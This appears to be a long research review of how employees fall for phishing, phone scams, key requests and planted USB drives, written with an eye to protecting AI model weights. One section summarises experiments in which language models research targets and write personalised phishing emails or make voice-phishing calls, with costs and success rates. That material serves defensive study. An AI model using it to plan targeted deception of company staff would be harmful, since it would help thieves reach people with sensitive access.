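Hydari and colleagues made two corrections to separate these explanations. To account for lasting differences between people, they adjusted for whether each person clicked on the first message, and for department, job status and number of messages. To account for each person's changing history, they weighted the data so that a surprising click counted more than a predictable one. After weighting, people who clicked and people who didn't had similar recorded histories, so those histories no longer explained differences in what the two groups did next.

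| Correction | Increase in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 percentage points |
| Changing history only | 9.8 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |

Correcting for both gives a larger figure than correcting for lasting differences alone, probably because the combined model leaves some of those differences in the result. The model behind the 1.4 points also allows for an unmeasured personal tendency to click. Standard software can't combine that feature with the weights, so the combined model has to rely on measured characteristics. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper bounds of the true effect.

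They conclude that most repeat clicking, 85% to 90% by their estimate, reflects who employees are, but that estimate uses the lower bound. At the upper bound, the corrections remove only about 40% of the original 11.6 points, so the conclusion is plausible but not established. Both bounds also hold only if no unrecorded factor drove successive clicks. An employee might, for example, click twice only because of two months of heavy deadlines.

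A positive effect also does not prove that the lesson did harm, because the university showed a lesson to everyone who clicked and so had no comparison group. The randomised trials are better evidence on that question.

The effect depended heavily on how similar the messages were. Hydari and colleagues coded each message for five persuasive cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and an apparent origin inside the university. In the combined model, a click raised the chance of the next click by 4.1 percentage points if the two messages shared no cues, and by 11.1 points if their cues were identical. People seem to be susceptible to particular kinds of message, so a test that uses only invoices will miss some employees who would respond to a colleague's urgent request.

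### Which lesson pages helped

When a training page had none of the design features that Hydari and colleagues coded, clicking a phishing link and seeing the page raised an employee's chance of clicking again by 6.2 percentage points. The increase fell to 1.3 points when pages used emotional warnings or simple rules of thumb. Adding clear instructions for reporting reduced it to 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pointing out the flaws in a fake login page also weakened the effect, but displaying the phishing email with its warning signs marked, as 14 of the 17 pages did, made it slightly stronger.

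These results only suggest what to test in a trial, because the university did not assign the pages at random. Only six campaigns used emotional warnings or rules of thumb, all from November 2018 onwards, and no campaign followed the last of them, so its effect could not be measured. All six messages also appealed to curiosity, which was itself associated with less repeat clicking. The three pages without a marked-up email all date from 2016. Other changes at the university over those years could have caused either result.

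Spending longer on the lesson page did not seem to help. The increase was 8.0 points for people who spent between 20 and 290 seconds on the page and 6.9 points for those who left within ten seconds or let it time out. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people learn from a friendly page with no penalty that clicking is safe. But employees chose how long to stay, and those who stayed may already have been less confident with email.

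### Grading a message's difficulty

Comparing employees or companies requires knowing how hard their phishing tests were. NIST's Phish Scale, which Rozema and Davis used in the fintech trial, rates this difficulty in two steps. Raters first count cues such as spelling mistakes, a suspicious web address or odd formatting. They then judge how well the story fits the recipient's work, which the scale calls "premise alignment". Messages with fewer cues and a closer fit are harder to detect.

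The grade depends on both the message and its audience. An email about an unpaid invoice is routine for an accounts clerk but strange for a software engineer, so NIST gives the same email different ratings for different job families, such as managers, lawyers and administrative staff. Dawkins, a NIST researcher, compares using the scale to considering how hard a school test was before judging the class.

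At the fintech firm, two security specialists rated each message independently and brought in a third if they couldn't agree. The messages they rated hard drew about twice as many clicks as the easy ones. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, also found that difficulty ratings closely matched click rates at a university, though they sent only four phishing messages.

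Without such a grade, a company that records 3% may have less careful staff than one that records 8%. Organizations also count different things. In a test at Eindhoven University of Technology, described in Cursor's *39 percent of TU/e falls for fake phishing email*, the 39% included people who replied to the message or forwarded it, some of whom may have been warning a colleague.

The scale is of little use for predicting what one person will do. In the fintech trial, difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, partly because clicks were rare. Rozema and Davis also question how well the scale will work for AI-written messages, which may contain few of the errors it counts. Their grades would then depend almost entirely on how well the story fits the recipient.

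### Job role and technical skill

The available records provide little evidence that an AI company's engineers would be harder to fool than the office workers and nurses in the large trials.

The most relevant data comes from the security company F-Secure. Connor (2022), in *Insight from a large-scale phishing study*, describes a test in which 82,402 people at four organisations each received one of four phishing emails. Two of the organisations had separate departments for IT and for DevOps, whose staff build and run the systems that deliver software. Their work resembles that of the infrastructure engineers at an AI company. The click rates were:

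| Organisation | DevOps | IT | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Another | 30% | 21% | 11% |

The technical departments were not unusually good at reporting either. In the organisation with the 11% average, they ranked twelfth and fifteenth out of sixteen. Yet among people who clicked, technical staff were more likely than others to say they had noticed phishing emails before.

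Two organisations are too few to show that technical staff are worse. Some staff may have opened the link deliberately to inspect it, and Rozema and Davis note that security tools and browser extensions can open links without the user. The message may also have suited these departments better than others. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same email is not an equally hard test for everyone.

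Other results are similar but weaker. In a simulation with 430 participants, Pavlica (2025) found no significant difference between jobs, including IT, although a sample that size could miss a moderate difference. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment at a large American university, found that faculty, research, human resources and payroll staff engaged with phishing emails more than most other groups. Faculty and research staff are the closest group to AI researchers in these records, but they work in every discipline.

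*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), a study of 1,350 students, found that those with cybersecurity training clicked less, but those who knew more about phishing clicked more. The finding about knowledge comes from a follow-up survey. About 70% of the students who answered it had clicked, compared with 55% of all those who received an email, so the survey over-represents students who clicked.

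None of these records has separate figures for software engineers at a technology company, let alone for people who train frontier models. A sensible starting assumption is that such staff click about as often as other employees on messages that fit their work equally well.

Attacks may also start in human resources or accounting. For *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025) interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and surveyed 93 people at nine organisations. Human resources staff described messages from people posing as executives and malware in job applications. Accounting staff faced false invoices, credential theft and ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays).

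Recruiters have to open attachments from strangers as part of their job, so general advice to avoid such attachments is of little use to them. Pfister and colleagues did not measure clicks, so their work doesn't show which departments are easier to fool. Of the 29 relevant earlier studies they identified, only five mentioned tailoring training to a role or department, and none tested whether training worked better in some departments than in others.

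### Workload, seniority and tenure

Time pressure has more support as a cause of clicking than most personal traits. Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023) sent four realistic phishing messages to 133 employees in a university finance division. According to Hydari and colleagues' summary, people were more susceptible if their workgroup was under greater time pressure or if they relied more on the formal IT support service. People at the centre of their colleagues' working relationships were less susceptible. The sample covered only 15 workgroups, but the finding on time pressure fits the Swiss employees' explanation that they clicked because they were busy.

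At Hydari's university, a click multiplied the odds of clicking next time by about 1.9 among the newest quarter of account holders and by about 2.7 among the longest-serving quarter, so long service did not protect people from repeat clicking. The figure was somewhat higher for faculty (2.6) than for other staff (2.3). These estimates don't correct for lasting differences between people, and they don't measure how often each group clicked overall.

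There is little direct evidence on seniority. Lain and colleagues found that the youngest employees clicked most, and that job type and how people used computers explained clicking better than gender did. But age is a poor indicator of rank, especially at AI companies, where young employees may have extensive access.

### Predicting who will click

Researchers have proposed many predictors of who will click, but few work consistently. Tornblad, Jones and colleagues reviewed 32, from personality to email habits, and found conflicting results for many of them. They also noted that existing models used only a handful. Canham and colleagues found that repeat clickers checked email more often but spent less time working online. Repeat clickers were also less inclined to effortful thinking and believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. The test took place shortly after the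 pandemic closed classrooms, so these traits may not identify repeat clickers elsewhere.

Models that use behaviour may do better. Hydari and colleagues describe a system by Abbasi, Dobolyi, Vance and Zahedi (2021) that followed 1,278 employees for a year and predicted 96% of visits to the most dangerous phishing sites. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged everyone would predict every visit. In a separate three-month test with 1,218 employees, warnings guided by the model led to three to six times fewer transactions on phishing sites than in the comparison groups. Such warnings are more useful than a list of risky employees because they can arrive when someone is about to make a mistake.

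Predicting which messages will succeed is also difficult. Sutter and colleagues trained a model to sort their 144 simulated attacks into easy, medium and difficult, and it was right 68% of the time at best. One of the most important factors was how well a message fitted the recipient's workplace.

### The employees who report

Reporting is a more stable habit than clicking. At Hydari's university, people who had reported one message reported the next 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else. A company can therefore identify its likely reporters much more reliably than its likely clickers, though these raw figures don't show why people reported.

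The reporting process also matters. In Connor's data, staff at an organisation with a reporting button in its email program reported 47% of the test messages, while staff at one without a button reported 13%. A third organisation had given the button to only two groups, which reported 44%, while the rest reported 11%. Neither comparison was randomised, but both differences are large and in the same direction.

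Reporting is still slow. In the first five minutes after delivery, more than three times as many people clicked as reported, and reports overtook clicks only after about half an hour. At the fintech firm, the median report took 21 minutes. An attacker who is ready to use a stolen login immediately may have finished before the security team reads the first report.

### From a click to a compromise

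A click is only a rough measure of danger. Users in the study by Sutter and colleagues clicked on 11.01% of messages but submitted login details in response to 5.29%, and two-thirds of the users never submitted any. The researchers did not check whether the details were genuine. Even a real password may be useless to an attacker if the company uses phishing-resistant sign-in. But a click alone can be enough for an attack if the page exploits a flaw in the browser.

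Companies also usually set their mail filters to let simulated messages through, so the failure rate measures only how people respond to messages that reach them. This overstates how exposed staff are to crude mass mailings, because it leaves out the real attacks that the filter would have stopped. It matters less for a message written for one engineer and sent from a colleague's hijacked account, which a filter is much less likely to catch.

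## Experiments with personalised and AI-generated deception

Most of the tests described so far sent the same few messages to thousands of people. Someone trying to steal model weights would be more likely to identify the people with access, research them and write to each one individually, so failure rates from mass mailings may understate the danger. AI language models now make this kind of targeting cheap. The best field experiment suggests that AI personalisation multiplies click rates by 1.5 to 2, and that a skilled person writing by hand does considerably better.

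### An early test on volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 people recruited around university campuses and randomly divided into groups of about 25. One group received a generic spam message, and another a message written by human experts. A third received messages from an AI system that had first searched the web for information about each person. The fourth received messages from the same system, but a person checked them and edited the text of about half.

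Of the people sent the generic message, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for the experts' message, 54% for the AI's messages and 56% for the edited AI messages. The gap between the generic message and the other three is too large to be chance. The evidence that the AI performed as well as the experts is much weaker, because the groups were so small that the difference is uncertain by nearly 28 percentage points in each direction. The experts also wrote a single message to suit their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

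The click rates probably don't carry over to a workplace. The volunteers had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to research, and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. But 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, so some may never have seen the message. Pfister and colleagues found that about 76% of the empirical studies of security awareness they reviewed also used students, simulated settings or convenience samples from one organisation.

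*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a later journal article reporting the same data, so its matching figures are not independent confirmation.

### A field test on university employees

The strongest evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The messages were part of mandatory security training, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. For some employees, an automated system searched the web for their email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message from a suitable invented sender. A senior security researcher also wrote to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two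 generic messages.

| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The published rate for AI personalisation is 10.0%, which counts messages that never arrived.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That overstates the effect, because the system could only personalise messages to people it could find online, while most of the generic messages went to people with no online information. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have some, which allows a fairer comparison:

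| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three rows, AI-personalised messages drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI-written generic message and about 2.1 times as many as the hand-written one. Even these figures partly reflect the choice of lure, since each generic message used only one story.

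The bottom row, which covers the people with the most public information, is the most relevant to AI companies because many AI researchers have papers, talks and personal pages online. Personalisation added almost nothing for this group. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had a lot of material, it tended to paraphrase and drift off topic, which made its messages less specific. They used small models that ran on their own hardware, and in a brief trial a commercial model produced better profiles. Today's frontier models are far more capable than any model in these experiments, so researchers can't count on a long publication list to protect them.

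The hand-written messages had a 24.2% click rate, which shows how much the model-written ones could improve. That rate comes from one person writing to 99 recipients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%. Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, but the writer spent only seven minutes on each target, and a more thorough attacker could do better. The university had also warned staff that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

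These results don't support the claim that AI had caught up with human experts by 2024. AI also did much worse in an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. Click rates reached up to 44% for AI-written messages and up to 79% for human-written ones. But all three experiments used models that are now out of date, so they don't establish how the best current models compare with people.

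### Fluent writing and personal details

AI can help an attacker by writing well, even without any information about the recipient. The Braunschweig results suggest that good writing alone adds little, since the two generic messages were about equally effective. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* reports a similar result among 9,129 recipients, who were about as likely to fall for AI-written imitations of internal email as for human-written ones.

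In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary, QR-code and AI-written phishing on the staff of three organisations. The study covered 36,699 people, and Czybik and colleagues report that click rates for the AI-written messages exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies. In some cases these messages did better than ordinary phishing. The AI did not tailor them to individuals, so the high rates reflect the lures and the workplaces more than personalisation. QR codes pose a separate problem because they hide the link inside an image. Pfister and colleagues describe both QR codes and AI-written text as ways to evade automated defences as well as deceive people.

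The accuracy of personal details in a phishing email matters more than their number. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail. The lowest mentioned only the person's workplace, and the highest added their name, job title, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the average convincingness score by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so those odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

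Details that matched a participant's routine made a message more believable, while wrong or vague details and requests through unusual channels made it less believable. Participants also rated messages from a named person who mentioned a real coworker higher than messages from a department. But the AI chose the senders, so other differences between the messages may explain the higher ratings.

As the level of detail rose, participants who did not want to open the link became less likely to report the message and more likely to delete it. If employees do the same at work, security teams will hear less about the attacks that are hardest to spot.

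All the participants knew they were looking at phishing, so the survey measures what seems convincing, not what people would do on a busy day. The same limit applies to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)*, in which participants rated AI-written targeted emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails.

### Phone calls made by AI

Noticing that a phone caller is an AI is different from refusing its request. An employee who suspects the caller is a machine may still help, since legitimate businesses also use automated callers. Employees may also refuse an AI caller that they believe is human.

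*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) measured compliance with live voice-phishing ("vishing") calls. The researchers paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a list of public and confidential information. Each participant took three calls from an AI system, without knowing that the callers were machines. In two calls the AI made harmless requests, and in the other it tried to obtain an executive's phone number or the secretary's login or social security number.

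| Instructions before the calls | Disclosed confidential information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also, the company has already suffered such attacks | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the information. Participants gave up the login less often (44%) than the executive's phone number (61%), but 6 of the 20 who received the strongest warning and were asked for the login still revealed it.

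The warnings appear to have worked far better than phishing training did in the large workplace trials. But participants heard them minutes before the calls and had nothing else to do, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would still help weeks later. The researchers also tested the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random.

Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for the request by email, and the AI then hung up. Deferring the request this way protects employees even if they don't realise the caller is a machine, so a company can teach it without teaching staff to recognise synthetic speech.

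After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers were AI, and 68% said the conversations had seemed realistic. Because participants gave this rating after learning the truth, it does not measure how many failed to detect the AI, and the experiment has no comparable figure for detection.

Real employees might comply less often than these volunteers, who had only fictional secrets to protect and were playing a helpful secretary. But the system was crude by current standards and often interrupted people who were spelling out a password. It used stock voices, so the results don't cover a clone of a voice the employee knows, or a video call with an apparent colleague. Criminals have used such impersonation in real thefts. A familiar voice or face would remove one reason for suspicion, but an employee could still insist on calling back.

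### What AI changes for the attacker

The largest measured saving from AI is in researching targets. Heiding and colleagues spent an average of 23 minutes researching each of four people by hand and 10 minutes writing each email. Their AI system did both for about four cents per person, and its research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In the Braunschweig experiment, each message took the AI about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents in total.

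Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful phone call attack at between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the participants. Given the success rates, both figures imply a cost of about $0.39 per attempt. Even if only one real call in a hundred worked, each success would cost about $39.

These savings matter less to a well-funded weight thief than to an ordinary criminal. Suppose 300 people at an AI company have access to the weights. At 34 minutes each, researching and writing to all of them by hand would take 170 hours, or about a month's work for one person. A crime syndicate or a state could easily assign someone to do that. An amateur with a few days to spare could not do it by hand, but could have AI do it for about $12. AI therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers in the first stage of a theft, though it does not provide the access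 or skills needed for the later stages.

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but their estimate is for mass fraud. They assume a payoff of $136 per victim and base their estimates of how often a click leads to money on online marketing. Neither assumption suits the theft of an AI model that cost many millions of dollars to train.

AI also makes it practical to send many different messages at once. One employee's report then protects fewer colleagues, because the security team can't just delete identical copies and has to find another feature the messages share. In the Braunschweig messages, the system reused its invented senders, but a careful attacker could avoid that mistake.

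There is less evidence on long conversations. In *PiMRef (2025)*, a paper on a phishing detector, researchers posed as cautious recipients and replied to real phishing emails, but the senders rarely put further effort into answering. A human attacker has to work on every reply, and AI largely removes that work. It is unclear whether longer conversations would fool more people. In the phone experiment, longer calls were slightly less successful, perhaps because they gave people time to become suspicious, or because suspicious people asked more questions. None of these experiments tested a deception that unfolds over days or weeks, which is how a patient thief might approach an engineer.

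### AI filters and their errors

AI can also help defenders detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. About 300 of the phishing emails came from the researchers' own system, so the test set had little variety. The model detected only 81% of ordinary phishing emails from online databases.

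The perfect record on legitimate mail is also weak evidence, since the test included only 18 such emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate messages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 18 right. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would hold up 100 legitimate emails a day at a company that receives 10,000.

Other detectors have mixed results. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Opara and colleagues in which AI-written phishing got past major email providers' filters, but a detector based on writing style achieved 96% accuracy. Style will become a less useful clue as more employees use AI to write legitimate email.

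The university at Braunschweig exempted the test messages from filtering during the campaign, but when Czybik and colleagues tested its commercial security system against their attack emails, the system flagged only 1 of 3,949. They therefore recommend that organisations assume some messages will arrive and some people will click. Their first priority is to limit the damage by restricting each account to the access its owner needs, dividing up the network and requiring multifactor authentication. For staff who can reach model weights, phishing-resistant sign-in would be safer than ordinary multifactor authentication.

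## Tests of employees by phone, in person and with planted devices

An email filter can't stop an attacker who phones an engineer or walks into the office. Researchers have tested these approaches much less than email, and mostly at universities. In the experiments with a live caller or visitor, about half of the unwarned staff complied with the request. Staff who had been warned were much less likely to comply, but in a small follow-up test, the effect of the warning was gone after two weeks.

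### How a social engineering audit works

Before a social engineering audit, someone with authority over the building and the computer systems has to approve it, because the testers would otherwise be committing fraud or trespassing. The organisation and the testers then agree on the scope, including whom the testers may approach, what they may not do, and who knows about the test. In an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, students tried to steal laptops from staff offices. According to the university's announcement, *Stealing for science* (2012), its security staff knew in advance, so that no student would end up in jail.

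To compare groups of employees, a test has to make the same request of everyone. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes a phone experiment at the same university in which four students read from one script. The researchers assigned callers to employees at random, and a student who recognised an employee's name passed the call to someone else. The researchers also defined failure in advance as downloading and running a program from an unfamiliar website, so an employee passed by refusing, even after talking to the caller for several minutes.

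In the final step, the debriefing, the callers told each employee that the call had been an experiment, asked why they had or had not complied, and asked them not to tell their colleagues.

Deceiving people face to face can do more harm than sending them a fake email. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that a badly run test can upset employees, violate their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. They designed two procedures to reduce the effect on staff and tried them over two years of tests. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, collected techniques from researchers, hackers and official guidance, then discarded those that broke a list of ethical principles. These limits are reasonable, but an audit that follows them omits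 some of what a real attacker might do, such as threatening an employee's family.

### Why few results are public, and why sellers' figures are hard to interpret

An email test can reach thousands of people in a minute, while every call or visit takes up a tester's time. Employees also tell each other about the tests, so testers have to finish before the news spreads and can't easily surprise the same people twice. Bullée and colleagues made all their calls on a single Monday and reached 48 people, about a third of the eligible staff in the building. Companies also have a reason not to publish bad results, which would show attackers where to try.

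In 2026, the American telecoms company Verizon included large-scale data on voice and text-message phishing simulations in its annual data breach report for the first time. Its analysts "struggled to find companies" that ran such simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The median click rate was 2% in phone-based simulations and 1.4% in email ones, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points that Verizon describes as a 40% increase. According to PhishingBox, which sells phishing tests, the phone category includes text messages and emails that ask the recipient to ring a number, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how often people give in to a live caller.

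Companies that sell phone tests also publish figures. Living Security reports that 6.5% of employees disclose sensitive data in a simulated call, but does not state how many people were called or define sensitive data. KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It's Ringing* (2026) promotes a phone-testing product with before-and-after figures that are nearly the same as those the company quotes for its email programme and are not results for phone calls.

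Success rates from security consultancies also don't measure how likely an individual employee is to let a tester in. A client usually hires a consultant to find a way in, so the consultant keeps trying until something works. A consultancy could get into nine out of ten offices even if very few employees let the testers in. The organisations that pay for such tests may also be unusually worried about their security, or unusually good at it.

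### Handing office keys to a stranger

The largest controlled test of face-to-face requests took place in university offices. For *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 testers to ask 118 employees for their office keys. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen group of the employees beforehand. Of those not warned, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those warned.

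The difference of 25.5 percentage points is too large to be chance, but with so few people it is uncertain by about 18 points in each direction. The University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) reports similar results for a larger sample of 162 people: 58.62% without the warning and 36.96% with it. Some employees gave away more than the tester had asked for. "We were often given a whole set of keys," Bullée said in the university's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), and these included the keys to people's homes and cars.

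Half of the testers invoked authority when making the request, but this had no significant effect. The testers seem to have succeeded mainly because people like to help and find it awkward to refuse a polite visitor.

The warning prevented many failures, but a persistent visitor would probably still have got a key. Suppose a stranger asks three employees in turn, each decides independently, and nobody raises the alarm. At the rates in the 2015 experiment, the chance of getting at least one key is 95% if none of the employees were warned and 75% if all of them were. In practice, an alert employee might call security after the first request and so protect the others, but the published rates cover only who handed over keys.

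### A phone call, and a warning that wore off

The phone experiment is small, but its subjects resemble the staff of an AI company more closely than the subjects of most other tests do. All 48 were researchers, from PhD candidates to associate professors, in nine groups. The callers, undergraduates aged 21 to 24, claimed that the researcher's computer had a problem and asked the researcher to fix it by running a program from an unfamiliar website.

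Some groups had received a warning one week earlier, some two weeks earlier and some not at all. The warning was a leaflet on how phone scams work and how to respond, and a card holder printed with a short reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

| Warning | Ran the program |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46.15%) |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 (9.09%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 (54.55%) |

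The warning appears to have worked very well for a week and then not at all. Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group did significantly better than each of the other groups, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.022. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) But the test they used is unreliable for such small groups, and an exact test gives about 0.06 for both comparisons. Bullée and colleagues also assigned the warning to whole research groups, so a few unusually careful groups could have produced much of the result.

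A second weakness is that the researchers counted anyone who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful to begin with, and some who had just run the program may have been reluctant to admit they had read it. Either would make the warning look more effective than it was. But the same rule applied to the two-week group, so all eleven people in it remembered the warning. Six of them still ran the program, which suggests that the warning had lost its effect even on people who remembered it.

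Bullée's thesis includes a larger phone sample of 92 people, in which 40% of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17.2% of those who had. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of the work, Bullée again reports that the benefit disappeared with a longer delay. The evidence that a warning helps is fairly good, but the evidence on timing comes mainly from two groups of eleven people, which is too few to establish two weeks as a precise limit.

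Phone tests using other methods have produced much lower rates. Researchers at Arizona State University made automated calls to 3,000 people at a university in 2017. According to ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), 3.7% may have entered their social security numbers overall, and 10.33% in the most effective version, which targeted people as employees. A recorded voice is easier to hang up on than a student who is waiting for an answer, and a request for a social security number is more obviously intrusive than a request to fix a computer.

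Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, showed or played 25 deceptive messages to twelve people in a laboratory and asked what they would do. The participants said they would respond to 48.3% of the ordinary phishing emails but only 6.6% of the voice messages, often because they distrusted phone calls or thought the matter should have come by email. Twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate, and they heard the voice messages as recordings on a tablet. Nearly half of the unwarned researchers at Twente complied when a real person called, so a general distrust of phone calls may offer little protection once someone is on the phone.

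### Stolen laptops and planted USB drives

An attacker can steal a valuable object without deceiving the person who holds it. For the laptop experiment, Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff under the pretext of a user survey. He asked them to chain the laptops to their desks, set a password and lock their doors when they went out. Students then made 60 theft attempts, 30 of which succeeded.

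Some staff had left their doors unlocked. In other cases, a student persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to open the office, posed as a technician, or claimed to need a laptop left in a supervisor's room. A researcher who follows every rule can still lose a computer because someone else in the building was trying to help. At an AI company, such a theft could expose model weights if the laptop holds them or gives access to the systems that do.

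In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010) combined such tests with records of real thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role, and that employees' security awareness mattered most. That reasonably explains how the thefts happened, but it doesn't show that awareness training would have stopped them. Universities are also open to the public, so access control should do more in an office where every visitor needs a badge.

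A planted device lets the attacker avoid meeting anyone. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois in April 2015. The files on the drives contacted the researchers' server when opened. People opened files on 135 drives (45%), the first within six minutes and half of them within about seven hours.

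Tischer and colleagues give the success rate as between 45% and 98%. The lower figure counts only drives on which someone opened a file, while the upper figure counts all 290 drives that passers-by took, since someone could have connected a drive without opening a file. The upper figure is too high because it includes 36 drives that, by the researchers' count, people returned without ever connecting. Excluding those lowers it to about 86%.

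Labels meant to arouse curiosity made little difference. People opened files on 50% of the drives marked "confidential" and 45% of those with no label. They opened files on only 29% of the drives with a return address, perhaps because the finder could contact the owner without looking inside. This difference could also be chance. Of the 62 people who completed a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive, and 68% said they had taken no precautions. Five had deliberately used a computer they considered expendable. In at least one case it was the university's, so the finder avoided the risk by shifting it to their employer.

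Most survey respondents were students, and none were faculty. But people opened 53% of the drives left in car parks, which were nearly all reserved for faculty and staff, and this rate was at least as high as at the other locations. An earlier test by Jacobs, which Tischer and colleagues cite, found that people opened 11 of 30 drives left in commercial areas. In another test, commissioned by the trade association CompTIA, people opened 17% of 200 drives left in public places in four cities. Even the lowest of these rates would be enough for an attacker who can leave a few dozen drives near an office. A company can avoid depending on its employees' judgement here by setting its computers to reject unknown devices.

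### Short tests and patient attackers

These experiments all test how people respond to a single unexpected request, usually with a few minutes to decide and a stranger waiting. They are good evidence that ordinary politeness and time pressure are enough to make many people comply. The attackers were also unskilled. If undergraduates with a script can get researchers to run an unknown program, the weakest attackers in RAND's classification can take this first step too.

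The experiments provide almost no information about a well-funded attacker who keeps trying for months. Such an attacker could learn the names of projects and internal tools, become a familiar contact, and wait for a week when the colleague who would normally check a request is away. After a refusal, the attacker could try a different story. One-off tests might therefore underestimate how often this kind of attack would succeed.

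These figures could also be too high for an AI company. An office key or a slow computer matters little to most academics, while an engineer who works with model weights knows they are worth stealing. The testers also took no personal risk. A real intruder can be arrested, so in-person visits should be rare except by attackers with a lot to gain. A caller in another country risks much less. According to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026), criminals compromised dozens of organisations in 2025 by phoning employees.

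None of the experiments tested the reverse case, in which an attacker posing as an employee calls the help desk, whose staff are there to help. The Twente results can't show whether help-desk staff do better because they handle such requests every day, or worse because refusing one means failing a colleague who may really be locked out.

### Targeted warnings and general training

Warnings about a particular kind of deception have had much larger effects than general training. The warning reduced failures by about 40% in the key experiment and by about 80% after one week in the phone experiment. Embedded email training at UC San Diego Health reduced them by about 12%. The volunteers who took calls from an AI system also gave away far less if they had just been warned.

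Part of this difference comes from the design of the tests. The successful warnings came shortly before the attack and covered the same kind of request, whereas staff in the email trials faced many different lures over several months. The warning experiments were also far smaller, and small experiments tend to attract attention when their results are dramatic.

Reviews of the wider research reach similar conclusions but find more modest effects. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Narrowly focused interventions worked better than broad ones, and intensive interventions worked better than light ones. These comparisons are between different experiments, so the narrow interventions may have done better partly because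 their tests were easier.

Later reviews found different average effects. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student analysis of experiments from 2015 to 2021, found an average of 0.503 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. Seinstra (2023), in *Information security awareness training to combat social engineering attacks*, updated Bullée and Junger's work with 22 results from 2018 to 2023 and found an effect of 0.161, which was not statistically significant. The two periods overlap, so the choice of experiments probably explains much of the difference.

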